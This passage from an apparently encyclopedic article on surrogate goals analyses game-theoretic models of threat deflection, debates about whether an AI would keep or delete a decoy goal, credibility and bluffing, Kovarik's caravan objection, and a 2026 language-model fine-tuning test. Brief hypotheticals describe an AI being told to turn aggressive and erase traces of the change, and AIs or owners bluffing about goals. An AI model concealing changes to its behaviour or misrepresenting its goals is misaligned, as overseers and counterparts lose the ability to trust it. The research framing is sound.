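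| Lower response to default threats: concession rate of 50% | 17.5 | 26.5 | 28, or 45 if the threatener overlooks the surrogate | More executed threats against the original goal, and possible punishment by threateners who can't switch |

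## How uncertainty changes the weight needed

A 1% discount on carrying out the surrogate threat is enough only if both sides know what each threat costs and how the target will respond. In practice, each side knows things the other doesn't. Baumann points out that a threatener may know how costly it would be to carry out either threat, while the target may know better how bad execution would be compared with giving in. From what the target knows, the surrogate may look like the more attractive thing to threaten, but the threatener makes the choice and may know things that favour threatening the original goal.

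A larger bonus makes deflection more likely but weakens the target's bargaining position. In December 2019, Baumann published two short mathematical models of this tradeoff. In one, the threatener is unsure how vulnerable each of the target's goals is, and both sides know how unsure it is. In the other, the threatener knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, but the target doesn't.

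### A threatener unsure of the target

Baumann begins with a single number for how vulnerable a goal is to threats. It can reflect how much the target cares about the goal, how costly the threat is to carry out, and how third parties would punish the threatener. Xi is the threatener's estimate for the original goal and Xs its estimate for the surrogate. Both are random variables, since the threatener isn't sure of either. W(x) is the threatener's utility from threatening a goal of vulnerability x, and it rises with x. The threatener picks the surrogate only if

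E[W(Xs)] > E[W(Xi)],

where E stands for the average over everything the threatener thinks possible.

If the threatener knows both numbers, this reduces to Xs > Xi, and a tiny bonus is enough. If W is a straight line, only the average vulnerabilities matter, so a tiny bonus in the average is enough. If W flattens out, a tiny bonus may not be enough, because the threatener's loss if the surrogate proves less vulnerable than expected is larger than its gain if the surrogate proves more vulnerable.

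W flattens partly because a target can't concede more than 100% of the time. In the worked example, a surrogate threat costing 10 is worth 17.5 to the threatener if the target has α = 0.5 and concedes 50% of the time, and 27.4 if the target has α = 2 and concedes 72% of the time. If the threatener thinks both kinds of target are equally likely, the surrogate threat has an expected value of 22.45, which is less than the 26.5 it expects from the default threat. The average α is 1.25, which would be a generous bonus if the threatener were sure of it.

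Uncertainty makes the surrogate more attractive to a threatener that profits mainly from unusually vulnerable targets, because its W gets steeper. Baumann shows that if such a threatener knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly, a higher average vulnerability for the surrogate is more than enough to make it prefer the surrogate. But no margin works for every threatener if there is some chance that the surrogate is less vulnerable than the original goal, because there is then some W for which the threatener prefers the original goal.

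#### How large the margin has to be

To get numbers, Baumann assumes that vulnerability is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. This is plausible if vulnerability is the product of many independent factors. Let M be the mean of the logarithm and σ its standard deviation, with subscripts i and s for the two goals. The average vulnerability is exp(M + σ²/2).

Suppose W(x) = x^a for some positive a. If X is lognormal, X^a is lognormal too, and its logarithm has mean aM and variance a²σ². Its average is therefore exp(aM + a²σ²/2). Putting this into the condition for both goals, taking logarithms and dividing by a gives

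Ms + aσs²/2 > Mi + aσi²/2.

The surrogate's expected vulnerability must be more than exp((1 − a)(σs² − σi²)/2) times the original's. If the threatener is equally unsure about the two goals, this factor is 1 and any bonus is enough.

But the threatener will usually know less about the surrogate. Baumann gives the example of a fist fight, in which you assume that a punch in the face will work because everybody dislikes being punched. If your opponent claims to mind a light tap on the chest even more, you can't rely on such general knowledge.

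If the threatener knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly (σi = 0) and σs = 1, then with a = 0.5 the surrogate's expected vulnerability must be about 1.28 times the original's. Baumann also considers W(x) = 1 − 1/x, which describes a threatener that does very badly if the target turns out to be almost invulnerable and gains little from high levels of vulnerability. The condition becomes Ms − σs²/2 > Mi − σi²/2, and the required factor is exp(σs² − σi²), or about 2.72 for the same values of σi and σs.

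The table gives the factor for other values of σs, again with σi = 0. The second column gives the range, in multiples of the median, that the threatener thinks has about a two-thirds chance of containing the surrogate's vulnerability.

| σs | Likely range | Factor for W(x) = √x | Factor for W(x) = 1 − 1/x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 to 1.11 | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 to 1.65 | 1.06 | 1.28 |
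| 1 | 0.37 to 2.72 | 1.28 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 0.14 to 7.39 | 2.72 | 54.6 |

The required factor rises so steeply with σs that a target would often do better to reduce the threatener's uncertainty than to compensate for it. With W(x) = 1 − 1/x, halving σs from 1 to 0.5 reduces the factor from 2.72 to 1.28. But Baumann suspects that a target can influence mainly Ms, because σs describes the spread in the threatener's estimate. A public record of how the target responded to earlier surrogate threats might narrow that spread.

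The factor of 1.28 is less worrying than it looks, because spreading out a lognormal distribution around a fixed median raises its average. With W(x) = √x, the surrogate's median vulnerability could be 22% below the original's and the threatener would still choose it. If designers can match the medians, this threatener needs no further bonus. With W(x) = 1 − 1/x, the surrogate's median has to be 1.65 times the original's, so the problem is real whether designers compare averages or medians.

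These factors also aren't values of α, since vulnerability covers more than the cost of execution. Baumann leaves out how much the target loses by becoming more vulnerable, and he says it is unclear whether real threateners' utility functions produce a severe tradeoff. The model still shows why a bonus large enough for one threatener may be far too small for another.

### A threatener with private costs

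The other model extends the game with private information, in which θ was the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat. Baumann replaces θ with two payoffs, θO for a threat against the original goal and θS for a threat against the surrogate. The threatener knows both, and the target knows only how likely the different values are. The target loses T, judged by its original goal, if a threat against that goal is carried out, and loses nothing if a threat against the surrogate is.

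Baumann assumes that the threatener fully believes in the surrogate goal, so it threatens the surrogate whenever θS > θO. If p is the chance that a threat is carried out, the target gains

p × T × P(θS > θO).

The target pays for this through higher demands. Let k be the credibility of the threat, from 0 to 1. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains from a deal, (kT − R)(R − kθ), so the concession is R = k(T + θ)/2. A threatener that switches from θO to θS can therefore demand k(θS − θO)/2 more. Since it switches only when the difference is positive, the average loss to the target is

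(k/2) × E[(θS − θO)+],

where the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero.

In Baumann's example, θO and θS follow independent normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of θO is 0 and the mean of θS is μ, so μ measures how threatener-friendly the surrogate is. Baumann sets the mean of θO to 0 for convenience, but thinks θO is more likely to be negative. The difference θS − θO has mean μ and variance 2. The chance of deflection is Φ(μ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected value E[(θS − θO)+] is μ × Φ(μ/√2) + exp(−μ²/4)/√π.

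The last two columns of the table show the gain minus the bargaining loss for k = 1 and two values of pT. Here pT is the expected harm from execution without a surrogate goal, measured in standard deviations of the threatener's private payoff.

| μ | P(θS > θO) | E[(θS − θO)+] | Net gain if pT = 1 | Net gain if pT = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 4.72 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 0.16 | 7.00 |
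| 2 | 0.92 | 2.05 | −0.10 | 8.19 |

Some bargaining loss remains even at μ = 0, because the threatener picks the surrogate exactly when it would rather carry out the surrogate threat. A friendlier surrogate deflects more threats but increases the bargaining loss in each negotiation. When the stakes are low, a surrogate that deflects 92% of threats leaves the target worse off than having no surrogate.

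#### The best degree of friendliness

Baumann plots the gain and the loss separately and doesn't calculate the best μ, but it follows from his formulas. Raising μ slightly increases the gain at the rate pT × exp(−μ²/4)/(2√π) and the loss at the rate (k/2) × Φ(μ/√2). At the best μ the two rates are equal, so

pT × exp(−μ²/4)/√π = k × Φ(μ/√2).

With k = 1, the solution for μ is about 0.2 when pT is 1, which deflects 56% of threats, and about 2.7 when pT is 10, which deflects 97%. Larger stakes therefore justify a friendlier surrogate, but because normal distributions have thin tails, μ rises slowly, to about 4.0 when pT is 100 and 5.0 when it is 1,000. If a few threateners had very strong private reasons to prefer the original goal, deflecting the last of them would require a much larger bonus.

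The worked example, where pT is 15 and k is 0.5, shows how much difference private information makes. Suppose the threatener still loses 10 on average by carrying out the default threat, but its losses from the default and surrogate threats vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 2. A surrogate threat with an average loss to the threatener of 9.9 now deflects only about 51% of threats. It saves the target 7.7 and raises demands by 0.3. The best surrogate threat has an average loss to the threatener of only about 4.1. It deflects 98% of threats, saves the target 14.7 and raises demands by 1.5, for a net gain of 13.2.

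#### Costs that vary together

Baumann concludes that with private information a target can't make the bargaining loss arbitrarily small and still be likely to deflect threats. This holds for a given amount of uncertainty about the difference θS − θO, which a well-chosen surrogate can reduce. If θO and θS had a correlation of 0.9 instead of being independent, the target could deflect 92% of threats with a μ of about 0.63 instead of 2, and E[(θS − θO)+] would be 0.65 instead of 2.05.

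Burnt money has this advantage in the advertising case because the target can know which threat the threatener prefers without knowing the threatener's finances.

But default threats may have side effects that the surrogate can't match. Baumann notes that a punch may knock an opponent unconscious and so prevent him from hitting back, which a tap on the chest can't do. An attacker who values this possibility has a reason to prefer the punch, no matter how much his opponent claims to dread the tap. The target could in principle offset this with a larger bonus, but it would have to guess how much each attacker values the side effect.

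### Threateners who decide whether to follow through

The formula for the gain uses the same p for every threatener. But in the game behind Baumann's model, a threatener carries out a threat only if its θ is at least zero. The threateners who would have carried out a threat against the original goal therefore have a high θO, which also makes them the hardest to deflect, because θS has to be even higher.

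Among threateners whose θO is at least zero, the chance of deflection is 25% at μ = 0, 58% at μ = 1 and 85% at μ = 2, compared with 50%, 76% and 92% among all threateners. Using these lower chances in the formula for the gain raises the best μ from 2.7 to about 3.1 when pT is 10. When pT is 1, every value of μ leaves the target slightly worse off than having no surrogate. Baumann warns that for some stakes no degree of friendliness may be worthwhile. His example with normal distributions produces that result only with this correction, because with a fixed p a sufficiently unattractive surrogate always brings some tiny benefit.

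More seriously, the same assumption also means that a threatener that can choose between two threats is more likely to find one it is willing to carry out, and a target that understands this will concede more. In the normal example, half of threateners would follow through on a default threat. At μ = 0, 75% would follow through on whichever threat they preferred, and at μ = 2, 99% of those who chose the surrogate threat would follow through.

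If k rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the concession in the bargaining formula rises by an eighth of T. With T = 100, that is 12.5, which would cancel most of the 15 that the target saves in the worked example by deflecting every threat. This loss and the gain both grow in proportion to T, so larger stakes alone no longer justify a friendlier surrogate.

The argument from larger stakes still holds if threateners bind themselves to follow through however much it harms them, because the choice of threat then doesn't affect credibility. It also holds if the target commits to conceding to surrogate threats only as often as it would have conceded to default threats, even when it finds the surrogate threats more credible. This commitment is stronger than DiGiovanni's concession equivalence, which requires equal responses only to equally credible threats.

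### The other assumptions

If the threatener doubts that the target sincerely holds its surrogate goal, the surrogate threat becomes less attractive, and a higher cost ratio can offset this only up to a point. In the worked example, if the threatener saw more than about a 5% chance that the target was bluffing and would never pay, it would stick with the default threat even if the surrogate threat cost nothing to carry out.

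The bargaining loss depends on how the two sides settle on a concession. If the threatener can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand, it will ask for everything the target expects to lose without a deal. That loss is kT regardless of θ, so a friendlier surrogate doesn't raise the demand unless it raises k. If the target can dictate terms, the concession changes by k(θS − θO), twice as much as in the Nash solution. The best μ at pT = 10 then falls from 2.7 to about 2.1.

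Applying the Nash solution to private information is also odd, because if a higher θ earned a larger concession and every threat ended in a deal, each threatener would claim to have a high θ. So either all threateners get the same concession or some negotiations fail. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) examines the general problem of whether any efficient bargaining procedure can take the parties' private information into account. Baumann's average loss doesn't depend on the answer if the two sides base a common concession on the average θ of all threateners. The surrogate raises that average by E[(θS − θO)+], so the expected loss to the target is the same as before.

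Kenkel and Schram (2023) give a further reason for caution in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, which examines countries that can pressure each other with sanctions, cyberattacks or support for rebel groups as well as war. Contrary to the usual models, they find that a country with a higher private payoff from war may get a worse settlement or be less likely to fight. A surrogate goal likewise gives the threatener another way to apply pressure, so a better payoff from carrying out one threat may not always bring a larger concession.

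The basic tradeoff remains for any distribution of private payoffs. Making the surrogate friendlier can only raise both the chance of deflection and the threatener's gain from switching. How much of that gain comes out of the target's payoff depends on the bargaining.

#### New threateners and a cheaper incentive

Baumann's formulas cover only threats that would have been made anyway, not the new ones that a surrogate more favorable to threateners may attract. Suppose the target loses 4 in concessions to each new threat. When pT is 10, the best surrogate brings a net gain of about 8.4 per existing threat, so about two new threats for every existing one would cancel the benefit. When pT is 1, the net gain is only 0.22, and one new threat for every 18 existing ones would cancel it. The case for a generous bonus is therefore much more robust when the stakes are high, as long as the bonus doesn't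 also make threats more credible.

Where new threats are the main worry, a target can instead concede slightly less often to default threats, an option that Oesterheld and colleagues mention. In the worked example, if costs vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, the target needs a surrogate threat that costs 6 on average to deflect 92% of threats with a discount, and demands rise by about 1. If both threats cost 10 on average, the target can deflect the same share by reducing its concession rate for default threats from 70% to about 68.7%. The target then loses only about 0.1 per threat, mostly because threateners still choose whichever threat costs them less.

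The disadvantage is that 8% of threateners know about the surrogate but have private reasons to keep making default threats, and the target now refuses them a little more often. With T = 100, the extra refusals hardly matter. With T = 10,000, the target loses about 5 per threat on average from these refusals, compared with about 1 from the discount. For catastrophic threats, the target therefore still loses less with a friendlier surrogate, even when some threateners have these private reasons, provided that the surrogate attracts few new threats.

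## What must stay fixed after the goal is adopted

After a target adopts a surrogate goal, later decisions by the target, its owner or the threateners can undo the redirection. The target might drop the goal, threateners might not believe the target has it, or one side might bargain harder because conflict has become less harmful.

### Keeping the goal

An agent normally has a reason to preserve its goals, because if it stops wanting something, it will stop working towards it. Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that a decoy is an exception. In his example, the AI's utility function heavily penalizes writing down a certain number, which would happen only as a threat or because a fault had reversed the AI's goals. The AI can therefore work out that this event is a danger only because its utility function describes it, and that it should leave the description out of any successor it builds. Yudkowsky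 says such a utility function is not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with it would prefer a different one. He points out that the AI would be using the same reasoning as the designers who added the penalty.

This argument is stronger for reversed goals than for threats. A reversed successor with the penalty would fill the universe with paper instead of suffering, and the AI considers the paper worse, so it deletes the penalty. Deleting a surrogate goal, however, would lead threateners to target the original goal, which the target cares about as much as before. In the worked example, the modified target expects to lose 43 from threats whether or not its successor has the surrogate goal. It gains nothing by deleting the surrogate goal unless that goal has attracted extra threats or higher demands.

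Replacing the surrogate is more tempting. Baumann points out that the modified target may want to use the same trick again. It now hates platinum spheres, and 15 of its expected loss comes from spheres that threateners make after a refusal. If it also came to hate cubes, and threateners switched to them, it would avoid that loss. It would then want protection against cubes, and so on.

Spheres and cubes make no difference to the original goal, so this series of changes does no harm in itself, but it may use up a lot of resources. Suppose the target expects a single threat and each change of goals uses resources worth 2, including those needed to convince threateners. Judging by its current goal, the target expects a net gain of 13 from each change. After eight changes it has used 16, more than the 15 the original goal gained from the redirection. Threateners who lose track of the changes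 may also go back to threatening the target's life, since they can be sure it cares about that.

#### Ways to stop the regress

Baumann suggests that the target could value keeping its modified goals. In the example, it would have to value this at more than 13 to resist another change, and at nearly 1,500 if the threatened harm were a hundred times larger. A desire that strong could also block changes that have nothing to do with threats. There may be undiscovered good reasons to change one's utility function, so making changes impossible could be a mistake, a point Baumann credits to Johannes Treutlein. A narrower desire to keep only the surrogate would leave the other goals open to correction. But either desire gives threateners something new to threaten. Someone able to tamper with the target's software could threaten to rewrite its goals, and carrying out that threat might well harm the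 original goal.

Developers might get the same protection from a ban on unapproved value changes, which they already want. DiGiovanni treats this ban as an obstacle to adopting a surrogate goal, but it would help preserve one that developers had built in from the start.

Yudkowsky's own patch was to choose a surrogate event that would happen anyway. Suppose the event happens every year unless someone spends 5 to prevent it, and the target counts it as a loss of 100. A successor without the surrogate goal wouldn't prevent it, so by its current values the target would lose 95 a year by deleting the goal. This gives the target a good reason to keep the surrogate, but doesn't stop it from adding another. It can go on preventing the event and also come to hate cubes, which saves the same 15 as before. The patch therefore answers Yudkowsky's objection about deletion but doesn't stop Baumann's regress.

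A dormant surrogate, which becomes active only when someone makes a threat, does better on both counts. Until then, the target judges by its original goal. The trigger protects that goal, so Baumann thinks the target has no incentive to remove it. The temptation to add cubes arises only once a threat has activated the surrogate, and by then the threatener has already chosen what to threaten. A fast AI might still prepare for the next threat while the surrogate is active. The designers could prevent this by making the surrogate cover only the current threat and switch off afterwards.

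An agent that follows updateless decision theory chooses a whole policy in advance, so it doesn't need to change its values. Threateners who can foresee that policy would return to default threats if the agent refused every surrogate threat. The agent therefore concedes to surrogate threats to protect its original goal, and it never acquires a second set of values that might also need protection.

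Baumann considers the regress unproblematic for updateless agents. But an updateless agent will use a surrogate only if no other policy does better, and refusing every threat might do better. The agent also has to remain updateless when a threat arrives and conceding looks like a pure loss. DiGiovanni therefore treats the resolution to decide updatelessly as a commitment in itself.

### Convincing the threatener

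The threatener acts on its beliefs about the target's goals, and it forms those beliefs largely by watching what the target does. Baumann sees a conflict between making a surrogate goal credible and keeping it from affecting the agent's behaviour when nobody is threatening it. An agent that often goes out of its way to avoid death gives observers strong evidence that it wants to live, but an ideal surrogate goal gives them no such evidence. They will therefore doubt the surrogate and threaten the original goal, which they find credible.

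Watching a target for longer doesn't help a threatener judge its sincerity, because a target that hates spheres and one that only claims to hate them behave the same way on any day without a threat. A threatener that starts with even odds will still have even odds after ten years without a threat. But the threatener in the worked example can tolerate at most about a 5% chance of a bluff. To get there from even odds, it would need evidence about 18 times as likely to come from a sincere target as from a bluffer.

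The strongest evidence that a surrogate goal is real would be a record of giving in to surrogate threats. But threateners who doubt the goal don't make surrogate threats, so the record never begins. A target could start one by making the first few surrogate threats especially easy to carry out, if threateners weren't too doubtful at first. A patient bluffer could do the same, meeting a few small demands to earn a reputation and then refusing a large one.

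#### Paying to be believed

Baumann suggests that an agent might spend some resources on its surrogate goal to show that it is sincere. If the agent receives one threat every five years and the surrogate goal saves it 15 units each time, spending more than 3 units a year this way would outweigh the benefit.

Spending to protect the surrogate is also limited evidence of sincerity, because a bluffer has more to gain from being believed. Measured by the original goal, a target that really adopts the surrogate saves 15 per threat, while a bluffer saves 43 because it can refuse every surrogate threat without losing anything, at least until threateners notice. A bluffer can therefore justify spending more to appear sincere. Unlike a bluffer, a sincere target would keep protecting the surrogate when it thought nobody was watching, but threateners can't easily observe that, and a good surrogate should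 avoid that kind of waste.

#### Why the target may hide its goal

Baumann says that after the change, the target has strong incentives to keep the surrogate secret, because people who learn that it hates platinum spheres may threaten to make one. This depends on whether the surrogate attracts new threats. The target benefits from secrecy if the surrogate is so easy to threaten that it brings in new threateners. But if each surrogate threat merely replaces a default threat, the modified target expects to lose 43 either way and gains nothing from secrecy. A surrogate that is close to threatener-neutral therefore gives the target little reason to hide it.

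Baumann advises announcing the change before making it. At that point the target still judges by its original goal, and it wants threateners to know about the change because their knowing saves it 15 per threat. But it would save even more by announcing the change and then not making it. Threateners know this, so they will want to check afterwards whether the target made the change.

#### Goals that others can inspect

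Baumann hopes that advanced AI will make such checks possible. Designers might build systems whose goals are transparent to everyone, or a threatener might run a faithful simulation of the target and compare its responses to a default threat and a comparable surrogate threat. Everyday behaviour would then no longer be the main evidence, so a surrogate could be credible without interfering with anything.

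The threatener must verify that the program it inspects has the surrogate goal, will do the negotiating, and will still have the goal when the threat arrives. The threatener must also consider the AI agent's owner, who never came to hate spheres and so would like the agent to refuse once a surrogate threat has arrived. An owner who can privately overrule the agent can bluff even if the agent is sincere.

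The threatener may also learn more from a simulation than the target wants, such as the largest demand the target would accept. And the threatener needs to be sure the target can't tell a simulation from a real threat. Otherwise, the target could give in to simulated threats and refuse real ones.

Baumann also suggests giving AI systems a surrogate goal from the start. Threateners would then still have to verify that the system has the goal, but not that its goals had changed. Such a system also has no earlier self that could profit from falsely announcing a change, though its developers could still make a false announcement.

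### Bargaining harder when threats are harmless

A target can keep its surrogate goal, convince everyone that it has done so, and still undermine the arrangement by becoming more defiant towards all threats. DiGiovanni cites this objection from the researcher Kovarik, who illustrates it with a merchant's caravan and a gang of bandits.

The caravan carries goods worth $10, and each side spends $1 on food. If the bandits attack with real guns and the caravan gives in, $2 worth of goods is trampled in the commotion and the two sides split the rest, so each ends up with 3. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys the goods and injures both sides. Now suppose the caravan promises to treat Nerf guns, which are toy guns that fire foam darts, exactly as it treats real ones. The bandits can then carry out the robbery without trampling anything. (In Kovarik's original version they simply come unarmed,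 with the same payoffs.)

| | Bandits use real guns | Bandits use Nerf guns |
|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | Caravan 3, bandits 3 | Caravan 4, bandits 4 |
| Caravan resists | Caravan −2, bandits −2 | Caravan 9, bandits −1 |

If caravans keep giving in, both sides gain 1 from the switch to Nerf guns. But the merchant decides before each journey whether the caravan will give in or resist, and the promise only obliges it to respond in the same way to both kinds of gun. Giving in earns the merchant 3 against real guns and 4 against Nerf guns, while resisting earns −2 and 9. Once more than half of the bandits carry Nerf guns, a merchant does better on average with a caravan that always resists.

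Such a caravan literally keeps its promise. It even satisfies DiGiovanni's definition of concession equivalence, because its probability of conceding is zero for both kinds of threat. But it can make real violence more common. If 80% of bandits use Nerf guns, a defiant caravan earns 6.8 on average and a compliant one earns 3.8, so merchants choose defiance. One ambush in five then ends in a gunfight, whereas none did when every caravan gave in.

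#### How the bandits respond

Bandits who meet defiant caravans get −1 with Nerf guns and −2 with real ones, so no single gang gains by going back to real guns if merchants don't notice. Kovarik shows that the outcome depends on the wider setting. If the bandits can visibly commit to real guns before the merchant instructs the caravan, the merchant's best choice is to have it give in. The bandits then get 3 instead of −1, so they go back to real guns.

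In another version, each side can leave. Bandits can become farmers, which is worth 1 to them, and they do so when caravans become defiant. That is a good result if they are bandits. But they might instead be rangers who also keep the forest clear of monsters, so that the merchant loses by travelling without them. In that case the rangers quit and get 1, and the merchant abandons the route and gets 0, whereas each had 3 before Nerf guns were introduced.

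If the same merchant and bandits meet repeatedly and care about their long-run average payoff, they may be able to keep the original benefit. The bandits can use Nerf guns as long as caravans give in, and threaten to return to real guns if caravans start resisting. This is only one of many possible equilibria, though. In the worst case, each side believes it is moving first. The merchant commits to resisting because it expects Nerf guns, while the bandits commit to real guns because they expect the merchant to back down, so people get shot.

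This can happen without anyone planning it. An owner might tell an AI to become more aggressive and to remove all traces of the change, but owners might also gradually come to prefer tougher negotiators without asking why, or copy whatever earned the most last season. In Kovarik's evolutionary model, in which more profitable strategies spread, Nerf guns replace real guns, and then defiant caravans replace compliant ones.

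Kovarik contrasts this with an ideal case in which the representatives have already left and nobody can change their instructions. A "Surrogate Fairy", whose existence nobody had suspected, then offers the owners a contract that replaces the worst outcomes with milder ones. Signing can't hurt anyone, because every decision about how hard to bargain came before the offer. Real owners know about the fairy in advance, so they can take the contract into account when making those decisions.

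#### Promising not to harden

The most direct reply is to make the promise cover defiance too. The merchant would first work out what its caravan should do if bandits had only real guns, then stick to that answer whatever they brought. In the example, the caravan would give in. Bandits should leave their real guns at home only in return for this stronger promise, because under the weaker one they can end up with −1 instead of 3.

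A merchant that has made the stronger promise will later be tempted to break it. One defender of surrogate goals compares this to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the player to take only that box and not the smaller sum beside it. Once the predictor has acted, the player would gain by taking both, but players disposed to take both find the box empty. On this view, an AI that becomes defiant as soon as defiance benefits it is badly designed, and its failure doesn't count against surrogate goals.

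Kovarik agrees that the stronger promise would work, but doubts that anyone knows how to make it. Once Nerf guns are in general use, it may be unclear what the merchant would do in a world with only real guns, or even who the merchant would be, because that world would have had such a different history. Kovarik thinks the promise is more realistic for a single AI with a decisive advantage over its rivals, though such an AI might discover surrogate goals without help.

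#### Building a reputation

A merchant might instead become known for honouring the rule. Bandits would use Nerf guns against its caravans and real guns against everyone else's. The merchant would earn 4 per ambush and its rivals 3, so it would outcompete them unless bandits attacked it much more often.

Kovarik answers that bandits can easily find out which merchants accept the Nerf rule. But they can't see whether a merchant's caravans resist more often than they would have if nobody had invented the rule. An established merchant can partly solve this by publishing how often its caravans resisted before Nerf guns and promising to stay at that rate. A new merchant has no such record, and an old rate becomes less relevant as routes and bandits change.

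#### Paying a lawyer by the substitute payoffs

Oesterheld considers the requirement less unrealistic than Kovarik does, and gives an example in which two parties each send a lawyer to negotiate. Each party signs a contract that pays its lawyer in proportion to the payoffs of the substitute game, in which harmless outcomes count as harmful, and that forbids any other payment. The lawyers may know that their clients don't mind the harmless outcomes. A client may even beg its lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer has a financial reason to ignore the plea.

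The merchant could hire a captain on the same terms, with pay based on 3 for giving in to Nerf guns and −2 for resisting them, as if the guns were real. The captain would give in, even though the merchant would make 9 if the caravan resisted.

The client still chooses the lawyer, and may hire a more aggressive one if they expect conflicts to be harmless. Oesterheld thinks clients would often use their regular lawyer and would find it hard to judge how aggressive different lawyers are. Kovarik suspects people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realize, but accepts that the arrangement could work for rare events, where there has been little selection for aggressive negotiators.

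#### Competition between owners

Kovarik worries most about the case where many people and institutions use AIs that interact repeatedly on their behalf. Owners who resist using more aggressive AIs will lose ground to those who don't. In the caravan example with 80% Nerf guns, defiant merchants earn 3 more per ambush than compliant ones, so the compliant ones may go out of business even if they are sincere.

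This objection is strong where threats are frequent and owners can quickly replace one AI with another. It is much weaker for the rare, catastrophic threats that motivate much of the interest in surrogate goals, because selection needs many rounds to work. Owners might still select for aggressiveness in everyday bargaining, which could then carry over into a rare crisis. Kovarik also mentions partial remedies, such as side payments to a party that would otherwise lose, or a commitment to leave an AI's bargaining policy unchanged for a fixed period.

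### Two kinds of independence

A numerical example shows why an agent might meet one of DiGiovanni's two conditions on demands, participation independence, but fail the other, foreknowledge independence. Two AIs have to divide a resource worth 100. The first AI can demand 50, which the second is certain to accept, or 60, which the second accepts 90% of the time. If the second refuses, they fight. The first AI would lose 100 in a real fight, but the two can also agree to make fights harmless, in which case it would lose nothing.

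If fights are real, demanding 60 brings the first AI an average of 54 − 10 = 44, so it should demand 50. If they are harmless, demanding 60 brings an average of 54, so it should demand 60. The first AI has to choose before it knows whether the second will sign, which it thinks is 80% likely. Demanding 60 then brings an average of 52, so it demands 60 and sticks to that demand whatever the second AI does.

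The first AI satisfies participation independence, because its demand would have been the same if the second AI hadn't signed. It violates foreknowledge independence, because it would have demanded 50 if it had *known* that the second AI wouldn't sign. If the second AI doesn't sign, there is a 10% chance of a real fight that a demand of 50 would have prevented.

The defiant caravan is in the same position. It resists whether the bandits bring Nerf guns or real ones, so it satisfies participation independence. But if the merchant had known the bandits would bring real guns, it would have told the caravan to give in. For the bandits, participation independence guarantees only that using Nerf guns leaves them no worse off than refusing to, and they do get −1 instead of −2. It doesn't guarantee the 3 they had before.

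Participation independence is also much easier to achieve. If both sides choose at the same time without seeing each other's choice, neither choice can depend on the other. DiGiovanni finds the argument for participation independence simple and the one for foreknowledge independence less clear, although some researchers consider foreknowledge independence important. Its main attraction is that it protects parties who stay out from facing higher demands.

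A counterpart that opts out might also bargain more aggressively against agents that take part. The existing results assume that participants needn't expect this, because they can offer a milder outcome only to counterparts that don't do it. But DiGiovanni notes that an agent may base its demands simply on whether its counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements at all, perhaps because it fears that others could exploit a more detailed response. Researchers don't yet know how well the results would hold if agents behaved this way.

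### Why the surrogate may have to come first

The first AI can get foreknowledge independence by adopting its surrogate goal before it chooses its demand, without working out what would have happened in a different world. Suppose the surrogate goal makes it count a harmless fight as a loss of 100. It then expects an average of 44 from demanding 60, whether or not the second AI signs, so it demands 50. If it chooses its demand first, it has nothing to lose from a harmless fight, so it demands 60. Adopting the surrogate afterwards doesn't lower a demand it has already committed to.

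DiGiovanni therefore thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. This is fairly easy for an AI that changes its own goals immediately, because the new goals guide everything it does from then on. It is much harder for developers who plan to add a surrogate goal to a later system, because the decisions they make in the meantime will shape how that system bargains. It isn't clear which of these decisions they would have to leave to a system that already has the surrogate goal.

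The order also matters to a gap that Oesterheld identifies in the justification for surrogate goals. Showing that they beat the default doesn't show that they beat every alternative. In the worked example, bluffing, refusing every threat, or giving a representative some other set of false values might each leave the target with a smaller expected loss than the 28 it faces with a surrogate goal. One of Oesterheld's possible solutions, "decision factorization", is to decide on the surrogate goal first and on other commitments afterwards. The target then only has to ask whether the surrogate would improve whatever policy it later chooses. In the worked example it would, unless the target always concedes. This closes the gap only if the target would choose the same policy with the surrogate as without it.

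## A test with language models

Everything so far assumes that designers can build an agent that takes a harmless threat as seriously as a harmful one. Oesterheld and colleagues published the first experimental test of this assumption in April 2026. They tried to get language models to respond to threats to burn money exactly as they respond to ordinary threats, giving both equal weight as defined above. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour) took place in April 2024, so the results don't describe current systems. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which partly funded the work, lists no replication among its 2026 publications.

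### The scenarios

The researchers used 101 short scenarios in which somebody threatens the user and the model recommends either giving in or ignoring the threat. GPT-4 drafted them, choosing from a list of topics that ranged from shoplifting to genocide. People then reviewed every draft twice and corrected most of them.

Each scenario comes in three versions. In the restaurant scenario mentioned earlier, the owner, David, knows roughly what it would cost ScamCo to spread rumours about him. ScamCo threatens to spread the rumours in the default version and to burn that much of its own money in the surrogate version.

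The remaining version contains a pointless threat, which costs the threatener just as much but involves something that matters neither to the user nor under the surrogate goal. In one scenario that the researchers gave GPT-4 to imitate, an airline demands that Miami's airport cut its landing fees by $30,000. The airline threatens to cancel a route, which would cost it $100,000 and the airport $6.5 million. In the surrogate version it threatens to burn $100,000, and in the pointless version to spend $100,000 cutting up pineapples.

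A model that gives in to a threat to waste pineapples is probably giving in to anything that sounds like a threat. The researchers count this as a mistake, but it wouldn't be one under DiGiovanni's broader proposal, which lets the threatener pick any costly but harmless outcome, such as wasting pineapples.

### Two awkward defaults

In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat. It is unclear whether this is a bad strategy, but it makes a surrogate goal trivial to implement, because a model that refuses every threat already responds the same way to threats of burnt money and threats of rumours.

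Other models, including strong ones, gave in to pointless threats as often as to default threats, so they would have appeared to have a surrogate goal before anyone gave them one. The researchers suspect that truly pointless threats are rare in the text that models learn from. Someone who demands $100 and threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves of bread if refused probably has some reason to think the other person would mind.

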